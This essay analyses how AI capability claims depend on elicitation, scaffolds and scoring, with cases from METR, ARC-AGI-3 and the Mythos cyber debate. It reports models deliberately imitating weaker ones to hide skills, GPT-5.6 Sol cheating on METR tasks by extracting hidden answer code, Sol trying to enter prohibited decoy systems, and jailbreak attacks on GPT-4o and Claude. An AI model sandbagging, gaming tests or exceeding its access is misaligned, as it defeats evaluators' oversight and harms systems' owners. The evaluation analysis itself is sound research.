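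Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for testers. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites earlier work in which researchers trained models to imitate the scores of a weaker model, and proves that no test of behaviour alone can detect an exact imitation. Suppose a wine judge can tell red from white but nothing finer. The judge will eventually catch a taster who can't tell them apart, because that taster will give the same answer for both. But a taster who can name the vineyard can just say "red" or "white", and the judge will never discover the finer skill. Tests can therefore show that a system draws certain distinctions, but not that it draws no others.

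Mahran's theorems are about drawing distinctions, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence. They also assume that the model can work out what a weaker model would answer. This may be difficult in practice, and a sharper evaluator might catch an imperfect imitation. Still, he seems right about safety arguments, because anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating.

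### Whether the claims are as firm as fragility

A specific capability claim, such as that a system can find software flaws, is false of most things, including a rock and UNIFORM. Like the claim that a glass is fragile, it covers cases that did not occur. Observers can agree on whether it is true once they know the conditions, though there are many more conditions to state than for a glass. Models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can run identical copies thousands of times but can break a glass only once.

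Someone who understands glass can examine a vase and predict that it will break, without hitting it, but nobody can yet examine a large model's weights and predict, with similar confidence, everything it could do. We also know what sort of blow breaks glass, but there is no standard test that reveals a model's capabilities, and someone may find a better prompt next month.

The claim that a system has a capability can be about as certain as the claim that a glass is fragile, but it is usually much less certain that a system lacks one.

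### Why one success outweighs many failures

One well-documented success shows that a system can do a task at least some of the time under the conditions of that run. A success is well documented if the record of the run is complete, nobody supplied the key idea, and the answer wasn't in the training data. Measuring how often the system succeeds takes more runs.

When a model fails an evaluation, that shows only that the elicitation used (the prompts, tools and extra training meant to bring out the model's best performance) didn't work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's evaluation gives a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or better guesses about the model's strengths might do more with it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only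 a claim about a testing configuration.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a harmless example of the gap. Its main experiment used 300 ordinary storytelling and problem-solving tasks to test when three models offer solutions that break normal cause and effect, such as supernatural ones. In a separate check, researchers explicitly asked for such solutions, and the models produced them in 80–87% of trials. The check was exploratory, with only 30 trials per model, but it is enough to show that a model can leave something out of its ordinary answers and still be able to produce it.

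Failures are still some evidence that a system lacks a capability. If it fails 300 independent attempts in a row, we can be about 95% confident that its success rate in that set-up is below 1%. But running the same poor prompt another 3,000 times would mostly give us a more precise success rate for that prompt, and very little evidence about what the model can do with a better one. Failures by several skilled teams using different methods would be much stronger evidence.

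### How much elicitation recovers

Researchers can measure how much poor elicitation misses by hiding a capability and then trying to recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this on models trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the capability without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower subject area. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the answers, rewarding good ones often worked too, though less reliably. Capabilities that no one hid deliberately may be harder to recover.

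Training very few of a model's weights can greatly improve its performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compared models fresh from their initial training with the same models after full fine-tuning, which is further training in which all the weights can change. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to 50% of the gap in performance, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. If a model scored 20% before full fine-tuning and 80% after it, closing 95% of the gap would raise its score to 77%. But the model might be able to score higher than 80%, so these results don't show that elicitation finds 95% of a model's capability.

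Fine-tuning might teach a model something new, and Harding and Sharadin agree that, strictly speaking, it creates a different model. They still count success after fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took very little computing power. Similarly, a student who can speak French after a two-minute reminder must have known some French already.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure the size of the reminder. As a model learns from a series of examples, the method adds up the surprise of each correct answer, in bits. An answer adds 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2 bits if the model gave it a quarter. The method then subtracts the total those answers would have under the fully trained model. Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no, and the model starts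 by giving each answer a probability of one half. The result is about 1 bit if the model learns the pattern after one example, and about 1,000 bits if its predictions don't improve until it has seen 1,000. If the answers are random, the result is near zero because there is no general pattern to learn.

*Bits That Count* reports experiments in which bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In some cases, a single example was enough. This is promising for safety testing, since a dangerous capability that takes one example to bring out is a very different risk from one that would take a million. The asymmetry remains, though, because the examples have to be of the right kind, and testers can only try the kinds they think of.

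### One model, three scores

People can agree on what a system did and still disagree about whether it counts as success. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the system runs.

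METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
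|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The tasks take people a day at most, so the two larger figures extrapolate far beyond what METR tested. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

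Under the conditional analysis, it seems better to discard the cheating runs, because a system that goes looking for the answer isn't directed at the task. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval is very wide, with an upper end almost 900 times its lower end. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five.

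Counting cheating as failure gives a steadier figure, but it may be too low, since Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success measures a different ability, because the runs in which Sol cheated are good evidence that it can find and exploit bugs in test environments but poor evidence that it can do long programming tasks. Someone worried about hacking might care more about the ability to exploit bugs.

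The required success rate also matters. METR's post gives only 50% horizons for Sol, but an 80% horizon must be shorter if success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. Suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. With a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 2.8 hours, because a quarter of the length gives odds of four to one. The 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. The real figures depend on how steeply Sol's success rate falls, but saying that Sol "can do 11-hour tasks" would mislead anyone who needs the work done properly nearly every time.

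### The full form of a capability claim

The claim "This glass is fragile" becomes precise when we specify the height of the drop and the type of floor. A capability claim needs more detail. The example in this table is invented.

| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards | A named model and scaffold with a code scanner, safeguards off |
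| Task | The set of problems, and whether they could be in the training data | Finding one unpublished flaw in each of 50 banking programs |
| Conditions | What the system receives and what it may do | Full source code, no hints, no internet access |
| Effort | Work put into elicitation, then running time and number of attempts | 20 days of work on prompts and tools, then one attempt of up to 10 hours per program |
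| Success criterion | What counts, who checks it, and how cheating is scored | A demonstration that triggers the flaw, checked by an engineer, with cheating scored as failure |
| Reliability | Success rate and its uncertainty | 30 of 50 programs, or 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points |

These details, which a claim like "This AI can hack banks" leaves out, allow someone else to repeat the test or show that a different scaffold does better.

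If the system had found none of the 50 flaws, the testers could conclude only that, after 20 days of preparation and in these conditions, its success rate on programs like these is probably below 6%. To conclude that it cannot find flaws in banking software, they would also need good reason to think that the system was trying and that more effort or better tools wouldn't have helped.

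## Dividing a test result between model and scaffold

A tester can state the model, the scaffold and every condition of a test and still not know how much of the result is due to the model. Anyone who plans to use the same model in another scaffold, or a better model in the same scaffold, needs to know this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same set of games.

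### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, an AI benchmark published by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out the rules and the goal. Scores compare the actions a player takes with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it finished.

ARC Prize tested Astra in September 2026 with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model select which notes to carry forward. The other, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between calls, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

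These are the results on the benchmark's "Semi-Private" games, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
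| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 points at high effort. The adapter also cost less than the standard scaffold at every setting. Even with reasoning effort off, Astra scored far higher in the adapter than it did at full effort in the standard scaffold.

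After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison, which TNW had itself published, changes both the model and the scaffold. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a scaffold in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on this benchmark, cleared every level. A near-perfect result therefore doesn't distinguish Astra from a rival model unless both ran in the same scaffold.

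### Adding ability or withholding it

One could say that the adapter gives Astra an ability it lacks, or that the standard scaffold withholds something Astra normally has.

OpenAI argued for the second view before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post from July, examined why Sol had done so badly. The official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. (These are different games from the ones in the table above, so Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9%.)

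OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move, and had only a list of moves and a few notes, would play badly, but we would attribute that to the strange conditions rather than to an inability to play chess.

ARC Prize uses a standard scaffold because it wants to compare models from different companies through the same interface. It also believes that a future AI with general, human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games this way, deciding for itself what to write down. One can also argue that memory between calls is the scaffold's job rather than the model's.

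Both sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about which conditions are normal. This is much like asking whether a glass wrapped in packing material would "really" break. Whether the adapter does any of the puzzle-solving matters more for assigning credit. Nothing in either company's account suggests that the adapter contains information about the games, and the reasoning it preserves came from the model. So it seems fair to credit Astra with the ability to solve these games, provided something keeps track of its reasoning. The 62.7% then measures how well Astra does when it has to rely on its own notes.

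The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort off, when the model should produce little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation, may therefore account for much of the gain. OpenAI's post gives a score for its two settings together but not for each one alone. ARC Prize can't settle the question by inspecting the preserved state, because outsiders can't read it.

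ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, one to handle combat and one to predict how the patrols would move. ARC Prize says to read these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no such tools. Credit is harder to divide here than when a model calls a ready-made calculator, because Astra wrote the tools itself and needed the scaffold only to run them.

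### Five comparisons

To find out what each part contributes, testers can make five comparisons:

1. **Keep the model and change the scaffold.** This shows what the scaffold is worth to that model.
2. **Keep the scaffold and change the model.** This shows what the model is worth in that scaffold.
3. **Run the same combination again, with nothing changed.** This shows how much scores vary by chance.
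4. **Run the scaffold without the model**, or with a trivial program in its place. This shows how much of the task the scaffold can do by itself.
5. **Check the connection to the test.** This shows whether the score measures the task at all.

People often don't rerun the test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 programming tasks in three widely used coding scaffolds. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. In a second run with the same setup, one scaffold scored 3.4 points lower than another. Taken alone, the second run showed a statistically significant gap, so someone who had done only that run would have reported a scaffold effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points, and no difference between scaffolds was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

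Faulty connections can cause much larger errors. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own early runs, the models had internet access. In 71% of their attempts, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

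A faulty connection between a benchmark and the testing system can also make a task impossible. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) connected more than 80 benchmarks to a common testing system, then had people review the hardest tasks. On four tasks from one benchmark, the software never triggered the events that the scoring program needed, so every attempt timed out whatever the model did. Reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken rather than difficult.

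### Why the credit may have no unique split

The smallest useful experiment has two models and two scaffolds. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Plain scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 20% |
| Newer model | 30% | 80% |

The newer model in the full scaffold scores 70 points higher than the older model in the plain one, but how much of that gain is credited to each upgrade depends on which came first. If a company upgraded the model first, the new model would add 20 points (from 10% to 30%) and the new scaffold 50 (from 30% to 80%), so most of the credit would seem to belong to the scaffold. If it upgraded the scaffold first, the scaffold would add 10 points (from 10% to 20%) and the model 60 (from 20% to 80%).

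Both calculations are correct. If the effects of the two upgrades simply added up, the newer model in the full scaffold would score 10 + 20 + 10 = 40%. The other 40 points appear only when both upgrades are present, an effect statisticians call an interaction. These points can't be divided between the two upgrades, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

We could average over the two orders, which gives the model 40 points and the scaffold 30. In game theory this average is called the Shapley value, and it is a reasonable way to share a bonus between two teams. But it is a convention, and the shares would be different if the company had started with a different model or scaffold, even if the final system were the same.

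The four success rates don't depend on any convention, and they are enough to answer most practical questions. For example, the full scaffold raises the success rate by 50 points for someone who already has the newer model, but by only 10 for someone limited to the older one.

A diagonal comparison in the table, which changes both the model and the scaffold, can also mislead. A company that sells the full scaffold could truthfully advertise that the older model in its product scores within 10 points of the newer model (20% against 30%), without mentioning that the newer model would score 80% in the same product.

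Interactions this strong do occur. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office tasks in imitation email, calendar, document and chat services. It varied two parts of the scaffold: written instructions for using each service, and a prompt with general rules of conduct. In one scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 0% of the ordinary tasks with neither part and 56% with both. Either part alone brought the more capable models to roughly 55–60%, so whichever part someone adds first seems to account for nearly all the improvement, and the other for almost none.

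### Why studies of scaffolds disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than which of several comparable models is inside it. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, with two runs of each combination. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| | Bare scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
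|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance of a model's scores across the scaffolds averaged 18.48, and the variance of a scaffold's scores across the models averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Variance uses squared differences, so the ratio makes the gap look larger than it is in points. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved a scaffold's score by 2.5 to 5.

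Much of this result follows from what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked the three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, and they made the first scaffold deliberately bare, with no way to retry or recover from errors. Without that scaffold, the differences between scaffolds shrink to 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal, and they limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength.

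They also found that every pair of models swapped ranks at least once as the scaffold changed, which would make leaderboard rankings less reliable. But for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, the swap depends on Kimi's half-point lead in the improved scaffold. That lead is a difference of one success in 200 attempts, so another run might easily reverse it.

Li and colleagues found an even larger scaffold effect. In the scaffold that all six of their models shared, success rates were between 0% and 8% without the instructions and rules, and between 39% and 63% with them. With them, the five best models were within 10 percentage points of one another. But the rates without them were extremely low because the models didn't know the commands for the services. The models made up commands, and 39–65% of the runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues attribute these low rates to a lack of information,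 not a lack of capability. They also warn that they refined the scaffold on the same tasks they used for testing, so it would probably help less on new ones.

Shi and colleagues ran a much bigger experiment, with eight models, 54 benchmarks and three attempts at each task, and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated how much each model and each scaffold affected the score, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, compared with 0.087 for scaffolds, or about 45 and 9 points if the scores are read as out of 100.

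Their models ranged from the small, cheap GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so it isn't surprising that the choice of model had a large effect. Their four scaffolds were all working systems, none as bare as the starting point that Li and colleagues used. Each model ran in only two scaffolds, a common one and one made by its own developer, so the experiment didn't test Claude in OpenAI's scaffold or GPT in Anthropic's.

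Liu and Han ran seven models and three scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks from a programming benchmark, and counted how many tasks passed in one run and failed in another. As a baseline, they repeated runs with nothing changed, and the outcome changed on 13% of tasks, or about six, in the median pair of runs. The outcome also changed on 13% of tasks when they changed the scaffold, and on 26% when they changed the model.

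Scaffolds can still matter. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, probably partly because it doesn't ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. That ended 34 attempts, nearly all of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other scaffolds. So a company that tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Scaffolds also differed in cost, by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

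In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general office and software tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

We can calculate an interaction between model and scaffold from Yao and colleagues' results. Qwen averaged 52.8 over the seven scaffolds, the scaffold Goose averaged 62.5 over the ten models, and all 70 combinations averaged 65.0. If the effects of model and scaffold simply added up, Qwen in Goose would score 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3. It scored 25.9, about 24 points lower. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smaller gaps in their results could be partly noise, but a gap of 24 points over 274 tasks is too large for noise to explain.

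| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Runs of each combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 of similar strength | 3, from bare to elaborate | 2 | Scaffold moves scores by 8.5–13 points, model by 2.5–5 |
| Li and colleagues | 6, five of them close | 1 shared by all models, with and without instructions and rules | 5 | Instructions and rules add 39–63 points, top five models span 10 |
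| Shi and colleagues | 8, from small to leading | 4 working scaffolds, 2 for each model | 3 | Model effects span 0.451, scaffold effects 0.087 |
| Liu and Han | 7, from weak to strong | 3 widely used products | 1–3 | New scaffold changes as many outcomes as a rerun, new model twice as many |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 widely used products | 1 | Scaffolds differ by 5–9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for the other |

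These results are mostly compatible. Whether the model or the scaffold matters more in a study depends on how much the models differ and how much the scaffolds differ. For example, the scaffold will matter more if the study compares similar models in very different scaffolds. A finding that the scaffold matters more than the model is therefore a claim about the particular models and scaffolds compared.

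The evidence suggests that going from no working scaffold to a decent one can account for nearly all of the difference in score. Switching between two mature scaffolds usually changes the score by a few points, but there are enough exceptions to justify testing the specific model and scaffold together before choosing. Astra's 37-point gap is consistent with this, because ARC Prize deliberately made its standard scaffold minimal.

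### A pipeline around a small model

Misjudging how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to a result is more serious when the task is dangerous. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes an experiment in which a system built around a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, found every security flaw in a test program. The system ran in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop. A reader who saw only the headline result might conclude that very small models are now expert at finding security flaws.

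The researchers wrote the program for the test. It had about 550 lines of code, including nine planted flaws and some harmless code that looked suspicious. The full system combined several copies of the model with a search for known risky patterns, test inputs written by people, and a standard tool that detects memory errors. It found all nine flaws.

They then removed the pattern search, the handmade inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. None of the model's inputs triggered any of the nine flaws. When they instead counted the lines of code the model flagged as suspicious, it had found two of the nine flaws and named the right type for only one.

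In a breakdown by component, the pattern search, the handmade inputs and the error detector found seven of the nine flaws. Another part of the system had already found the only flaw credited to the model's reading of the code. The natural next comparison would be a run without the model, which on this evidence would find most of the flaws.

The researchers had improved the system over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. They accept that the perfect score therefore predicts little about other software, and they base their argument on the gap between the full system's nine and the model's zero when used alone. The zero is reliable, because improving the other components doesn't improve the model itself. But the size of the gap also depends on the nine, and the full system would probably find a smaller share of the flaws in an unfamiliar program. An early version also produced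 a false perfect score because the software that collected the findings was reading the answers from comments in the code. Checking the connection to the test should catch this sort of fault.

The experiment tested only one size of model, so it doesn't show how a larger model would do without the extra components. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that systems generally matter more than models.

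### Small models and Mythos Preview

With a leading model, sceptics instead say that the developer has given its model too much credit. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, saying it was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis.

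For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE gave the models short pieces of code that it had already isolated. It states that this didn't test whether the models could search a whole project without help, but argues that a well-designed scaffold would isolate the code for them.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, reports that all eight of AISLE's models identified a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had called relatively straightforward. Only one of the eight fully identified a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, and one more got partial credit. The models also had hints. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt specified which feature of the code to consider and under what circumstances, whereas Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview the whole project and a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a flaw.

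This is a diagonal comparison, like the advertisement for the full scaffold in the invented table. AISLE compared small models in a very helpful setting with Mythos Preview in a much less helpful one. The small models' setting included isolated code and hints, both supplied by people who already knew where the flaws were. Nobody could provide that help in a search for unknown flaws.

False alarms are a further problem. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted AISLE's results on one set of tests and found that the models had reported a flaw in all 18 cases that had one, but also in 12 of the 18 that had none. Suppose a project contains 1,000 similar pieces of code and only one has a flaw. At that rate, the models would flag the real flaw along with about 666 false ones, so their reports alone would do little to locate it.

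Other companies' tests show how much results depend on the set-up. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security company Semgrep told several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for flaws in the right files but gave no hints. None identified either flaw. Most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in tests by another company, Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Opus 4.6 therefore got opposite results from two testers, so neither result should count as a fact about the model without a description of the set-up.

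AISLE later produced part of the evidence its argument needs. It built a scaffold that narrowed the search, and rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with models as cheap as GPT-5.4 nano. It didn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. This is decent evidence that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model on simpler flaws, but we still don't know whether it can on harder ones.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the scaffold matters most, since a scaffold is more or less what it sells. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who cited AISLE's work when he dismissed the claims about Mythos as marketing, is an adviser to the company. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, compared the company's record with Anthropic's and counted three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws for each in the same release cycle. Anthropic also has an interest, because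 it sells the model. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to give more weight to people who sell neither a scaffold nor a model.

The most useful analysis of this kind is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It separated finding a flaw from exploiting one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). AISLE's experiments don't bear on this result because AISLE asked models to reason about exploits but not to build them.

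Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Spending is separate from both the model and the scaffold, and if a comparison doesn't hold it fixed, the effect of a larger budget can be mistaken for an effect of the model.

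Individual projects have reported mixed results with Mythos. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms. But several other AI scanners had already checked curl, so there may have been little left to find.

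Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. It suggests that the model's skill at exploitation partly explains this, because a system that can build a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. If so, AISLE's tests missed much of the difference between the models because they used code already known to matter. A fairer test would run Mythos Preview and the small models in the same scaffold, on the same unsearched code and with the same budget, and count false alarms as well as flaws found.

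## Using capability claims in risk assessment and regulation

Suppose a well-run test shows that a system can find flaws in 30 of 50 banking programs. The risk the system adds for the banks depends on things the test didn't measure, such as whether criminals can get the system and whether they already had something as good.

### Five steps from a capability to a risk

To turn a capability claim into a claim about risk, an assessor needs to:

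1. Name who might cause the harm, which could include the system itself.
2. Work out what scaffold and tools they could put together.
3. Compare the result with the public baseline, meaning what the same people could do with what they can already get.
4. Test how far the safeguards reduce what they get.
5. Estimate the system's propensity, which is how likely it is to do something harmful in use, as distinct from whether it can.

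The choice of people affects all the later steps. A teenager will probably use the system as it comes, whereas an intelligence agency can build a scaffold for it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites AgentFlow, a program that automatically searches for better scaffolds. Using a model whose weights anyone can download, AgentFlow found ten unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. The work took 192 graphics processors seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $65,000, which a criminal gang could also afford.

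The baseline can change quickly. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced the model, the Institute reported that another developer's model had completed it in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, these results don't show that either model is better. The baseline should include only systems that the people in question can use, and Anthropic hadn't made Mythos Preview generally available.

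Testers often measure safeguards by how often attempts to get round them, called jailbreaks, succeed. The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as success. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an experiment in which five copies of a small model together made 225 attacks on each of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now outdated, with requests such as instructions for making explosives. An AI judge scored 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read every answer the judge had scored as a success and counted only those with concrete steps that someone could carry out. By that standard, 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o and none of those on Claude had succeeded. The judge had often counted Claude's neatly structured refusals as successful attacks.

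The exact zero depends on the judgment of a single reader who kept no record of individual decisions. But two automated graders that scored every answer against a published guide also found a large gap. They rated about 43% and 44% of GPT-4o's answers harmful, compared with 12% and 5% of Claude's. A bank that rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both without detecting this difference.

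A model's propensity to cause harm matters much more when nobody wants harm done than when a thief is directing the system. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* describes a test of whether OpenAI's models would enter prohibited systems when their assigned task was difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter decoy systems in 56% of the tests, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards Sol has in production. Astra stayed within its task. Sol's repeated attempts are solid evidence of a propensity. Astra's result is weaker evidence that it lacks one, just as failing to find a capability is weak evidence that it's missing. Astra might behave differently with other tasks, or in a setting that looks less like a test.

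### One model, several deployed systems

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two "configurations" of one model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 is available only through what Anthropic calls trusted access programs, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Whether the model can write a working exploit therefore has a single answer, but whether a deployed system can may depend on the configuration.

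Astra also effectively comes in several versions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when a safeguard flags one of Astra's actions in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may get a chance to review the action, but when a company's own software calls Astra directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards will sometimes flag legitimate work, so the same long job might finish in one system but not the other. Developers also keep adding systems after they have assessed a model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

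When Anthropic launched the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would show a similar level because both use the same underlying model. This is a sensible first guess, but an assessment of one system may not fully carry over to the other, because behaviour can depend on the scaffold as well as the weights.

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four models as customer-service agents for a simulated bank. The bank's manual had 40 sections, and its rules paraphrased EU law. In a typical case, a customer asks to withdraw from a loan agreement signed 30 days ago, though the limit is 14 days, and then asks for an exception. The simulation did not block forbidden actions, so a model broke the rule if it called the tool that carried one out. A case counted as correct only if the model did everything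 the rules required and nothing they forbade.

Each model handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. These are the percentages of correct cases:

| Model | Fixed workflow | Model chooses each step | Manual available only by search | Long customer history added | Second copy reviews actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
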